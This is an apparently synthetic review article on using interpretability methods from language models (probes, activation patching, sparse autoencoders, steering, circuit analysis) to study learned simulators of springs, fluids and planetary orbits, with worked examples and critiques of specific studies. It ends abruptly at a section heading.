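# Using interpretability tools from language models on learned simulations of physical and multi-agent systems

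## Learned simulators and the tools for looking inside them

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on data to predict the next state of a system that changes over time, such as a weight on a spring, a tank of water, the atmosphere or the cars at a junction. Conventional simulators solve equations written by people. A good one can take years to build and may still run too slowly to be of much use. For some systems, such as road traffic, nobody has the equations. A network that learns from examples avoids these problems and often predicts well, but it may have learned either something close to Newton's laws or a large number of regularities that happen to hold in the training data. The two are hard to tell apart until conditions change.

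Researchers who study language models have the same problem with text, and they have built tools for it. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that its methods were developed almost entirely on language models and lists transfer to other kinds of network among the open problems. Learned simulators are a good place to test this transfer because a physicist can often check the interpretation.

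### What a learned simulator computes

In its simplest form a learned simulator is a function f that takes the state s of a system at time t and returns a prediction for one step later:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ)

The state sₜ is a list of numbers, such as the position and velocity of every ball on a table. The hat marks a prediction. Many simulators use a window of the last k states instead of only the current one, giving ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, sₜ). The fluid simulator in *Hybrid Neural-MPM for Interactive Fluid Simulations in Real-Time* (2025) has this form. A window helps when a single state lacks information needed to predict the next one. For example, a photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging.

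A learned simulator predicts further ahead by taking its own outputs as new inputs. The resulting long prediction is called a rollout, and small errors accumulate over it. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, trained networks on single steps of simulated water, sand and a viscous material they call goop. For three-dimensional water with up to 13,000 particles, the mean squared error was 8.66 × 10⁻⁹ over one step and 10.1 × 10⁻³ over an 800-step rollout, roughly a million times larger. One cause is that the network's slightly wrong outputs are out of distribution when they return as inputs, meaning they differ from anything it was trained on. To counter this, the team added noise to the training data.

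Learned simulators of any design pass their input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation, h. Most of the simulators that researchers have studied internally use one of two designs.

A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens, computes an activation for each, and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. Tokens are fragments of words in a language model, but in a simulator they may be time steps or patches of fluid. *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) examines Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that represents a two-dimensional flow as a 32 by 32 grid of tokens.

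A graph network represents each object as a node and each possible interaction as an edge between two nodes. In each round, the network computes a message for every edge from the two nodes it joins, then updates each node's activation using the messages that reach it. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues connect all particles within a fixed radius of each other and run several such rounds. Their network then outputs an acceleration for each particle, and the simulator uses ordinary arithmetic to calculate the particle's new velocity and position.

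Games and multi-agent settings also involve policies, which are networks that choose an action a instead of predicting a state: aₜ = π(sₜ). A policy isn't strictly a simulator, though a good one may have to anticipate what the other players will do. Some networks fall between a policy and a simulator, such as Othello-GPT, which learned to continue transcripts of the board game Othello.

### The tools

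A *linear probe* is a linear function fitted to predict a chosen quantity φ, say the speed of a ball, from the activation:

φ̂ = w · h + b

The researcher runs the simulator on many states, records h, computes the true φ for each state, and fits the weights w and the constant b on part of the data. The fit is scored on the remaining data by R², the share of φ's variance that it accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The weights also define a direction, which is a fixed vector in activation space. A high R² shows that information about φ is present and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not that any later layer uses it. A simulator that receives the full state has all the information needed to compute energy, momentum or any other function of that state from the first layer on, so only the finding that this information is available in linear form can be a discovery. The researcher should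 therefore run the same probe on the raw inputs, on an untrained copy of the network, and on randomly shuffled values of φ. A low R² is also inconclusive, because the network may hold φ in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

*Activation patching* replaces part of the activation for one input x with the activation for another input x′ and lets the rest of the network run on. If M is some number computed from the output, the effect of the patched part S is

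effect = M(f(x)) − M(f(x, with the activation of S taken from x′))

For a simulator, x and x′ might be two states that differ only in the speed of one ball. The direction of the swap matters, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) sets out. Patching from the intact run into the altered one finds activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching from the altered run into the intact one finds activations that are necessary for it. A narrower version swaps only the component along one direction û, scaled to length 1:

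h_new = h + û (û · h′ − û · h)

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, apply this patch to directions that a probe has found. They accept a finding only if two controls, a probe direction refitted to shuffled values and a random direction, give results near zero. Patching gives causal evidence, but only for the chosen inputs, output measure and replacement. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), results differed when the measure or the method of corrupting the input changed, and there were tentative signs that some corruptions push the model out of distribution. A patch may also have no effect because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

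A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors d from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with at most k of the z's different from zero

In the top-k form, an encoder computes a score for every dictionary vector, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A feature is a dictionary vector together with the record of where and how strongly it is active. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald represented activations of 2,816 numbers using a dictionary of 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time. Researchers use such large dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis. As Bereska and Gavves explain it, a network can store more quantities than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The method is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. However, features start out as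 unlabelled patterns and are not always reproducible. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

A *steering vector* is a direction added to a network's activations in order to change its output in a chosen way. The common recipe takes the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of inputs and adds it with a strength α:

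v = mean(h for group A) − mean(h for group B), h_new = h + αv

*Physics Steering* (Fear, Bietti and colleagues, 2025) derives a steering direction from a network's activations on flows with and without vortices. If adding this direction to the activations changes the output as intended, the direction has causal influence. This doesn't reveal the mechanism, because the added vector may disturb several things at once. In a simulator, one can also ask, as Fear and colleagues do, whether the network now follows a modified but self-consistent physics or has only changed how its output looks.

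*Circuit analysis* traces which components produce a behaviour. It treats the network as a graph of components, replaces what component i sends to component j, and measures the result:

effectᵢⱼ = M(f(x)) − M(f(x, with the signal from i to j replaced))

The analyst removes connections whose effect falls below a threshold, and the remaining connections form the circuit. Testing every connection separately is slow, so faster variants use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. The analyst then checks the circuit by disabling it to see whether the behaviour suffers, and by disabling everything else to see whether the behaviour survives. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Of these tools, circuit analysis comes closest to describing a computation, though it can identify the components that matter without showing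 what each one computes.

### A worked example

Take a cart on a straight track, with position x in metres and velocity v in metres per second, and a toy simulator that predicts its position half a second later. The right answer is x + 0.5v. Suppose one layer of the simulator has just two neurons, and that for any state they hold

h = (x + v, x − v)

and suppose the later layers compute 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂, which works out to exactly x + 0.5v. Neither neuron holds a position or a velocity by itself. That is a common situation in real networks too, and one reason why researchers look for directions instead of inspecting neurons one at a time.

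A cart at x = 2 moving at v = 1 gives the activation (3, 1) and the prediction 2.5. Fitting a velocity probe on many such states gives w = (0.5, −0.5) and b = 0. Applied to (3, 1), the probe returns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is correct, as are its outputs for every other state, so R² = 1.

The patch uses a second cart at x = 4 with v = 3, whose activation is (7, 1). The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is û = (1, −1)/√2. Replacing only the first cart's component along û with the second cart's changes the first cart's activation from (3, 1) to (5, −1). This activation represents x = 2 and v = 3, the first cart's position with the second cart's velocity. The prediction becomes 3.75 − 0.25 = 3.5, which matches the equation for such a cart. Deleting the velocity component, a test called amnesic probing, gives (2, 2) and a prediction of 2, which is correct for a stationary cart at x = 2.

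The steering vector is the average activation of two fast carts (v = 3, at x = 1 and x = 3) minus that of two slow carts (v = 1, at the same positions), which is (5, −1) − (3, 1) = (2, −2). Adding half of this vector to (3, 1) gives (4, 0), which represents a cart at 2 metres with velocity 2, and the prediction is 3 metres. If the fast carts had instead been at x = 3 and x = 5, the difference would be (4, 0), and adding all of it to (3, 1) would move the prediction from 2.5 to 5.5 metres. Of those 3 extra metres, 2 would come from a change in position rather than speed, because the fast carts were further along the track on average than the slow ones.

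Patching can also mislead, though less obviously. Suppose the network stores the same information as h = (x + v, x), and its later layers compute 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂, which is again x + 0.5v. The perfect probe for velocity is now w = (1, −1). The first cart has the activation (3, 2), and patching in the second cart's velocity along the probe's direction gives (4, 1). This sets the velocity to 3, as intended, but also changes the position from 2 to 1. The two changes cancel, so the prediction stays at 2.5 even though the network uses velocity. This happens because the best direction for reading a quantity is not always the one that changes only that quantity.

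### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When someone writes that a network "has learned" velocity, or energy, or gravity, the phrase can stand for any of four claims. In rising order of strength:

1. Readable: a simple function recovers the quantity from the activations.
2. Controllable: changing the quantity inside the network changes the output.
3. Used: the network's own computation, on the inputs it ordinarily meets, depends on the quantity.
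4. Algorithm known: there is a description of every step from input to output.

A quantity can be readable from an activation without being controllable through it. In the earlier example, the activation is (x + v, x − v). If the later layers compute 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂, as they might in a network that only reports the cart's current position, the output is x. The velocity probe still scores R² = 1, but patching the activation from (3, 1) to (5, −1) leaves the output at 2. Liao and Cao call the two properties decodability and deployment, and they complain that researchers who probe physics models routinely mistake decodability for deployment.

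Being able to control a network's output by steering a quantity doesn't show that the network ordinarily uses that quantity. Suppose this position-reporting network has one more unit, which adds h₁ − h₂ − 10 to the output whenever that number is positive, and the training data contain no carts faster than 5 metres per second. Since h₁ − h₂ equals 2v, the unit is never active on those data. Steering at strength 5 produces the activation (13, −9), which represents a velocity of 11, and the output rises from 2 to 14 through a unit that plays no part in the network's ordinary predictions. To show use, an experiment should insert values like those the network produces by itself and check that the output changes by the right amount. It also helps to show that predictions get worse when the quantity is removed.

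Even when a quantity passes all these tests, the algorithm that uses it may remain unknown, and the obvious guess may be wrong. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives an example. A network is given that y is proportional to x, with x₁ = 2 and y₁ = 6, and has to find y₂ for x₂ = 5. It can compute the ratio y₁/x₁ = 3 and multiply by 5, or compute x₂/x₁ = 2.5 and multiply by 6. Both methods give 15, and they would agree for any other numbers, but only the first computes the constant of proportionality that a physicist would look for.

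In the same paper, Kantamneni and colleagues use their own scale with four criteria. They class the first two as correlational, namely that the quantity can be predicted from the activations and that better encoding goes with better performance. The third, which they class as weakly causal, is that the quantity explains most of the variance of some activation. The fourth, which they class as strongly causal, is that intervening on the quantity has predictable results. "Weakly causal" seems too strong a label for the third criterion, which involves no intervention, because an activation could mostly encode a quantity that the later layers ignore.

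An account of a network is faithful if it correctly predicts what the network does when someone changes its inputs or internal states. The network's algorithm can be called known only once an account meets this standard.

### How simulation data differ from language

These tools rely on assumptions from language modeling. A language model picks its next token from a finite list, and researchers usually measure a patch's effect by how much it raises one word's score relative to another's. A simulator's states are continuous, and its output may be thousands of numbers, so researchers have to choose what to measure, such as the next position of one ball, the total energy, or the error over a whole field. This choice matters because patching results depend heavily on the measure. Researchers also have to construct the altered input carefully. Swapping one city's name for another in a sentence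 still gives a sentence, but averaging two arrangements of solid balls may well put two balls in the same place.

Liao and Cao measure the effect of a patch after a single step so that errors that build up over a rollout don't distort the result. But an effect too small to notice after one step could be large after 800.

People write text using human concepts, so, as Fear and colleagues point out, it is unsurprising when a language model's features resemble those concepts. Numerical data from a fluid contain no word for "vortex". The network has to infer any structure from regularities in the flow, so there is less reason to expect its features to match textbook concepts. The features are also harder to label. With a language model, an analyst reads the passages on which a feature is active and can often guess what they have in common. With a simulator, the analyst looks at maps of activity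 or searches for a physical quantity that rises and falls with the feature, but among 22,528 features some will match almost any curve by chance. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald worry about reading too much into features just because they are sparse or consistent.

Physicists can also describe the same state in many equivalent ways, and a linear probe's score depends on which description they choose. Suppose a network stores the cart's velocity perfectly along one direction, and velocities are spread evenly between −3 and 3 at every position. A linear probe for v then has R² = 1, but one for v², and hence for kinetic energy, has R² = 0, because the best straight-line fit to a symmetric parabola is flat. The network still contains the information needed to compute kinetic energy. Kantamneni and colleagues address this problem by letting the probe search over combinations of powers of the quantity.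 Sometimes the designer has already fixed the coordinates. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues built one version of their network that receives each particle's absolute position and another that receives only the distances and displacements between particles. If a probe fails to find absolute position in the second version, that is because the designers left it out of the input.

Despite these difficulties, researchers have one large advantage: physicists know the governing equations for springs, planets and many fluids. The equations give the exact value of any quantity for every state, so nobody has to label data by hand. Researchers can also use them to list the methods a network might be using and the intermediate values each method would need, as Kantamneni and colleagues do. Finally, the equations determine how far the output should move after an edit, such as the 3.5 metres in the cart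 example, which allows a stricter test than is possible for most questions about text.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald call such knowledge "partial reference points". It is partial because the equations determine what the next state should be but not how a network computes it. The rules of the road or of a game are even less complete as a reference, since they limit what a driver or player may do without determining what they will do.

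## How a transformer predicts an oscillating spring

A weight on a spring is about the simplest system a learned simulator can predict, so it is a good test case for studying which algorithm a network uses as well as which quantities it represents. In 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues studied 25 small transformers on this task and concluded that the models probably use a textbook numerical method called the matrix exponential. There was little previous work in this area. Later studies of similar networks are consistent with part of the conclusion, but they also suggest other methods that the 2024 experiments couldn't have distinguished from the matrix exponential.

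### The spring and the training data

The spring's motion obeys the equation

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

Here x is the distance from the rest position, ẋ is the velocity (also written v) and ẍ is the acceleration. The natural frequency ω₀ sets how fast the spring oscillates, and the damping γ sets how quickly the motion dies away. An undamped spring (γ = 0) oscillates forever. An underdamped one (γ below ω₀) swings with shrinking amplitude, and an overdamped one (γ above ω₀) returns to rest without oscillating. If s stands for the pair (x, v), the same equation becomes

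ṡ = As, with A = [0, 1; −ω₀², −2γ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the matrix.

For the undamped case, Kantamneni and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences of 65 states, each with its own frequency ω₀, starting state and time step Δt. The transformers had one to five layers, activations of 2 to 32 numbers and a single attention head. *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), the journal version of the paper, explains that the inputs were raw numbers with no token embedding. The networks never received ω₀ or Δt, so they had to rely on the earlier states in the sequence, which is called in-context learning. Their predictions improved as the sequence went on and stayed accurate for frequencies outside the training range.

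### Three candidate methods, worked for one step

The researchers doubted that a transformer would use the analytical solution a physicist would write down, so they listed three numerical methods instead. Each method needs an *intermediate*, which they define as a quantity the network uses in its computation but that is neither an input nor an output.

An undamped spring with ω₀ = 1, stretched to x = 1 and momentarily at rest, has s = (1, 0). With Δt = 0.1, AΔt = [0, 0.1; −0.1, 0].

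The *matrix exponential* method multiplies the current state by

e^(AΔt) = I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …

where I is the matrix that leaves every state unchanged. For an undamped spring this infinite sum has a short form:

e^(AΔt) = [cos ω₀Δt, (sin ω₀Δt)/ω₀; −ω₀ sin ω₀Δt, cos ω₀Δt]

In the example, the matrix e^(AΔt) is [0.9950, 0.0998; −0.0998, 0.9950]. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives its first column, so the next state is about (0.995, −0.100). The weight has moved slightly towards its rest position and is picking up speed in that direction. The matrix is the intermediate, and the answer is exact for any time step.

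The *Taylor expansion* method uses only the first few terms of the sum, and its intermediates are the powers (AΔt)ʲ. The first term is the starting state, (1, 0), and the next three add (0, −0.1), (−0.005, 0) and (0, 0.0002). The total is again (0.995, −0.100) to three decimals.

A *linear multistep* method combines rates of change from several past states, and its intermediate is AΔt itself. One common version is

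sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + AΔt(1.5sₙ − 0.5sₙ₋₁)

The spring was at (0.9950, 0.0998) one step earlier, so this version predicts (0.9950, −0.1003).

The three methods are hard to tell apart at such a short step, but the training data included steps of up to a full period, which is 6.28 when ω₀ = 1. At Δt = 3 the correct next state is (−0.99, −0.14), while a third-order Taylor expansion gives (−3.5, 1.5). Kantamneni and colleagues point out that both approximate methods need short steps, which makes the matrix exponential the more plausible method for these data.

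### The four criteria and their results

The authors worked out their criteria on the proportionality task described earlier, y = wx. They trained another 25 transformers on it, with w hidden and different for every sequence. In full, for a method g with its own intermediate I, the four criteria are these:

1. Correlational: if the network uses g, its activations should encode I.
2. Correlational: if the network uses g, it should perform better when it represents I better.
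3. Weakly causal: if and only if the network uses g, I should explain almost all the variance of some activation.
4. Strongly causal: if and only if the network uses g, changing I to I′ in the activations should predictably change the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′), where X is the input.

For the springs, the test of criterion 1 used linear probes for the entries of each intermediate matrix. The test of criterion 2 correlated encoding quality with performance across the networks. Criterion 3 needs a *reverse probe*, which predicts the activation from the intermediate. The test of criterion 4 replaced the real activation with the reverse probe's prediction and counted the networks that still did better than guessing. The table gives the score for undamped springs first and for underdamped second.

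| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best probe R² | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| 2. Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| 3. Best share of activation variance explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| 4. Share of networks that beat guessing | 0.44 / none given | 0.44 / none given | 0.72 / none given |

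The matrix exponential ranks first on every measure for undamped springs. But 0.78 is noticeably less than "almost all the variance", and the two rival methods beat guessing in 11 of the 25 networks, compared with 18 for the matrix exponential.

The results on y = wx give a reason not to read too much into a failed intervention either. An intervention to set w to 0.5 worked in 4 of the 25 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. Some networks encoded w quadratically. Their outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as one would expect, since the two values have the same square.

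### How strong the intervention is

In a more demanding version of criterion 4, the researchers changed Δt or ω₀, computed the intermediate for the altered spring, generated an activation from it and inserted that activation into the network. They checked whether the network predicted the altered spring's motion. They show the Δt results for two networks, one of which they chose because the rival methods' reverse probes did best there. Activations generated from the matrix exponential gave the best predictions even in that network.

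This is the best evidence in the paper. Like the velocity patch in the cart example, it checks the output against a known correct answer. It also makes it unlikely that e^(AΔt) is a by-product that the later layers ignore.

The figure of 18 networks out of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to do better than guessing. Elsewhere in the paper, the baseline is to predict the mean of the data every time. Given the ranges from which the springs were sampled, that should produce a mean squared error of about 0.7, averaged over position and velocity. One of the two networks in the more demanding test had an error of 0.00035 before intervention, so its error could rise a thousandfold and still count as a success. The comparison between methods is more informative, since interventions based on the matrix exponential did better than those based on the other methods by an order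 of magnitude.

Another problem is that the intermediates are correlated. For an undamped spring, AΔt, (AΔt)³ and e^(AΔt) are all functions of ω₀ and Δt, so a network that encodes one of them will partly encode the others. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by constructing artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone. On criteria 1 and 3, the two rival methods scored about as well on the artificial activations as on the real ones. The researchers therefore suspect that the evidence for the rivals is a by-product of the matrix exponential. That's reasonable, but the matrix exponential's own scores could also be a by-product of a method they didn't test, and they say they can't rule out other methods working alongside it.

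### Methods that were not on the list

A model can contain the matrix e^(AΔt) without computing it as an exponential. In a personal research note, Ammar (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with attention and no other processing on a spring of fixed frequency and damping. The model sees one state at a time, and its relative error stays around 10⁻⁴ over a 200-step rollout. Ammar leaves open how the model makes its predictions, but its design nearly settles the question. With only one state to attend to, the attention weight is always 1, so the model reduces to a single matrix multiplication, plus perhaps a constant. For the predictions to be accurate, that matrix has to be close to e^(AΔt). Training found the matrix's four entries directly, so the model never has to compute an exponential.

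Every sequence in the 2024 study had a different spring, so the networks couldn't store one fixed matrix, but they could have estimated the matrix from the sequence. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) analyses sequences in which each state is a hidden matrix W times the one before, with W orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). It treats prediction as two steps, estimating W from the context and then applying it. The worked spring is a case of this, because its matrix is a rotation by 0.1 radians. Three consecutive states are normally enough to fit the matrix, since it has four entries and each observed transition supplies two equations. A network that worked this way would not need A, ω₀ or Δt, but it would still contain e^(AΔt) and could pass all four criteria.

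A more awkward rival doesn't use the full matrix at all. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, start from the fact that an oscillator sampled at regular intervals obeys an exact rule with no velocity in it:

xₙ₊₁ = a₁xₙ + a₂xₙ₋₁

For an undamped spring, a₁ = 2 cos(ω₀Δt) and a₂ = −1. In the example this gives 1.990 × 1 − 0.995 = 0.995, which is correct. The same rule works for velocity. It is exact for steps of any length, so long steps are not evidence against it, as they are against the Taylor and multistep methods. Its one intermediate, 2 cos(ω₀Δt), is twice a diagonal entry of e^(AΔt). If an activation held only that number, a reverse probe from the matrix exponential would explain it perfectly, and an activation generated from the matrix would contain the exact value the rule uses. Criteria 3 and 4 therefore can't distinguish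 the recurrence from the matrix exponential unless someone also tests the recurrence as a candidate.

Duthé and colleagues also show when attention can carry out this rule. They gave a single attention head the last two positions of a lightly damped oscillator and switched off the path that carries the current state around the attention layer. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so a single head followed by one output weight can only produce coefficients a₁ and a₂ with the same sign. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and 25 samples a second, both coefficients are negative, and the model reproduced the motion at its natural frequency of 7.12 hertz. At 500 newtons per metre, the coefficients have opposite signs, and the model lost the resonance until a second head was added. The networks in the 2024 study also had one head, but they received velocities and kept the path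 around attention, so this limit doesn't directly apply to them.

Other work describes the estimation as gradual. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), which predates the spring study, found that linear probes recovered the next state more accurately from deeper layers and with longer contexts. A seven-layer transformer's error fell with context length much like that of a hand-built optimisation procedure run for seven steps. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) reports that when the context gives none of a linear system's parameters, a transformer performs most like stochastic gradient descent, which improves an estimate a little with each example. These matches are weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because different algorithms can have similar error curves.

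Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, asked the question more broadly. For each of 100 pairs of systems, they trained a small two-layer transformer on one system and had it forecast the other without retraining. A network could estimate derivatives and integrate them, as a multistep method does, or it could estimate a *transfer operator*, which here is a table of the probabilities of moving from each region of the state space to each other region in one step. Bao and colleagues reconstructed the table implied by a network's forecasts and found that its dominant timescales closely matched those of the true system. The error also shrank with longer contexts at about the rate expected if the network was counting transitions. Most of this evidence comes from forecasts, not from edits to activations, and unlike the spring networks,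 these networks read rounded values of a single variable. Even so, the results are consistent with the work on hidden matrices, in that the network seems to estimate the step from one state to the next directly, without working out the equation and solving it.

For comparison, *Interpretable Physics Extraction from Data for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a network designed to learn A and then exponentiate it. On an electrical circuit with the same equation as the worked spring, frequency 1 and starting state (1, 0), it is accurate to the limits of computer arithmetic. Its method is known without probing because the designers built it into the network. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies larger, general-purpose language models forecasting physical systems, and reports sparse-autoencoder features that correlate with energy.

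### Why the damped spring is harder to explain

The evidence for the matrix exponential is much weaker when the spring has friction. The intermediates of all three methods together explain less than a quarter of the variance in the activations, and the matrix exponential is only slightly better than the multistep method as a probe target, at 0.54 against 0.51. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their finding generalises.

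They suggest three explanations. The network may use a method outside their list. It may need less precision, because a damped spring soon settles near zero whatever the details, and the encodings do fade later in the sequence. The intermediates may also be harder to encode, since damping gives the matrices more distinct entries.

The change in the training data probably matters as well. Time steps in the damped data are at most a thirteenth of the undamped period, to keep the motion from dying out too soon. At steps that short, e^(AΔt) is close to I + AΔt, so probes for the two should score about the same whichever one the network uses. That explains the near tie, but not why the intermediates account for so little overall. Training on undamped springs with equally short steps would show how much of the drop comes from friction and how much from the step size.

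In the damped experiments, transformers trained only on underdamped springs could also predict overdamped ones, given enough context. A physicist would use quite different formulas for the two cases, with sines and cosines in the first and only exponentials in the second. Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses a numerical method common to both. The result fits the missing candidates equally well, because an overdamped spring also has a fixed one-step matrix and obeys a two-step recurrence.

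### Transformers that write down the equation

A network can also be trained to produce the equation itself. ODEFormer, a transformer with 86 million parameters, reads a series of data points and writes a formula for the differential equation behind them. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects, spent three months looking for its method. They guessed that the encoder, the part that reads the data, first takes a numerical derivative,

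dx/dt ≈ (x(t + Δt) − x(t)) / Δt

and that the decoder, the part that writes the formula, then tries out functions of x until one matches.

The team tested the idea on logistic growth, dx/dt = Ax(B − x), where A and B are constants. Its solution is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at B. One attention head in the encoder attended mostly to the steep part. Linear probes could also find when the slope was greatest, but they did poorly at predicting how steep it was, which is what a derivative would provide. A logistic curve is always steepest where x reaches half its final value, so a head that detects the halfway point would also attend to the steep part without computing a derivative. The team calls the result preliminary and notes that a network could find the steep region without taking derivatives everywhere.

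The evidence for the rest of their hypothesis was weaker. Probes found little sign that the decoder keeps a score of how well a candidate formula fits, although most of the scores were close to 1, which left the probes little variation to learn from. Features from sparse autoencoders had no clear mathematical meaning, and ODEFormer's answers stayed stable even when the team severely altered the activations those features describe. The team suspects that the important processing happens in the attention layers or in the decoder, where they hadn't yet applied sparse autoencoders.

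## Whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned gravity

As with springs, there is more than one way to predict where a planet will be. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and this was enough to predict positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

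F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also accounts for tides and falling stones, where the ellipses are no help.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits and concluded from their tests that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to the model's design and report that three changes produce a network that represents gravitational force. The results support somewhat less than either paper claims. They show that one particular model couldn't apply gravity to new tasks and that design choices strongly affect what a linear probe can read from a network. Neither study tests which quantities a network uses to make its predictions.

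### The orbits and the transformer

The training set has 10 million sequences, each describing a different solar system with one to ten planets. The star has between half and five times the sun's mass, and the orbits have semi-major axes (half the length of the ellipse) of 0.3 to 42 times Earth's distance from the sun. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other because it is small, so every planet follows an exact ellipse. Each sequence lists the coordinates of the star and planets at regular intervals, which are one week in half of the sequences and six months in the rest. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* used six-month intervals throughout.

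The transformer has 109 million parameters and works like a language model. Each coordinate between −50 and 50 AU falls into one of 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU (2 million kilometres) wide. Each bin is a token, so the model predicts a position as one token for x and another for y. It predicted better with these tokens than with coordinates given as plain numbers.

On held-out solar systems, the model's R² is above 0.9999, but repeating each planet's last position would already score about 0.998. The model's squared error one step ahead is about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, which is better evidence that the model predicts well.

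### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the model had learned by studying how it generalises. They didn't look inside it with linear probes because a probe can read out a quantity that the model may not use. A learning system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when several fit the data. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics, given a few examples of an unfamiliar quantity, would try to explain it using masses, positions and velocities. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should do something similar when researchers fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on a new task.

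The procedure has five steps:

1. Create 100 small tasks. In each, the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of the six numbers that describe a planet's state, and there are 100 labelled examples, each from a different sequence. (The researchers drew 50 random sets of weights per task and kept the set that best preserved the distances between states.)
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each task.
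3. Have all 100 copies make predictions for the same held-out inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how far apart the predictions are, averaged over the copies.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and compare.

If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x by the copy fine-tuned on task D, the similarity of two inputs is

I(x, x′) = −(average over all D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²)

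Suppose there are only three copies, and they predict 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 for one planet and 2.1, −0.9 and 0.4 for another. The similarity is −0.01, so the model treats the two planets as being in nearly the same state. If the predictions for a third planet are 0.3, 1.2 and −0.7, its similarity to the first is about −3.1. The test is whether the states that the model treats as alike are the same ones that the oracle treats as alike. No single prediction has to be right, since 100 examples allow many reasonable answers.

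If the model's similarities matched the oracle's perfectly, plotting one against the other would give a 45-degree line. The transformer's results were well away from that line. Its fine-tuned copies made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

### The force law implied by the predictions

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. For the eight planets of the solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, scaled so that the largest force on each planet was 1. The model's predictions for the other points were poor. This is probably the most damaging result in the paper, because the scaling removes the masses and leaves a fairly easy task. Earth's orbit is nearly circular, for example, so its scaled force is almost constant in size and points at the sun.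 A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answers for the most similar labelled states, did well when given the true state and the same number of labels.

To look for a force law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the unscaled strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 test points, which they call galaxies. With predictions from the nearest-neighbour method, it found Newton's law all five times. With the transformer's predictions it found a different formula each time, such as

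F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance r at all.

The paper interprets this as the transformer behaving as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A more mundane possibility is that the network's predictions don't follow any simple formula, so the search returns whichever one happens to fit each sample best. The formulas would then differ even though all five samples come from the same fine-tuned network. Under either explanation, the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

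The model also can't work out the size of the force from the trajectory, because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star. The two labelled points from each test system supply the missing information, but to use them the network has to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 systems, which has little to do with whether it has learned gravity.

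A second experiment partly answers this objection. It used another transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range. The ratio of the two masses can be calculated from the relative size of the orbits, and their sum from the period. The results were nearly identical, and the implied law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance. However, each body has at most a hundredth of the sun's mass. At a separation of 20 AU, a pair would take more than 600 years to complete an orbit, so many of the sequences can only have shown a small arc.

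### Doubts about the probe

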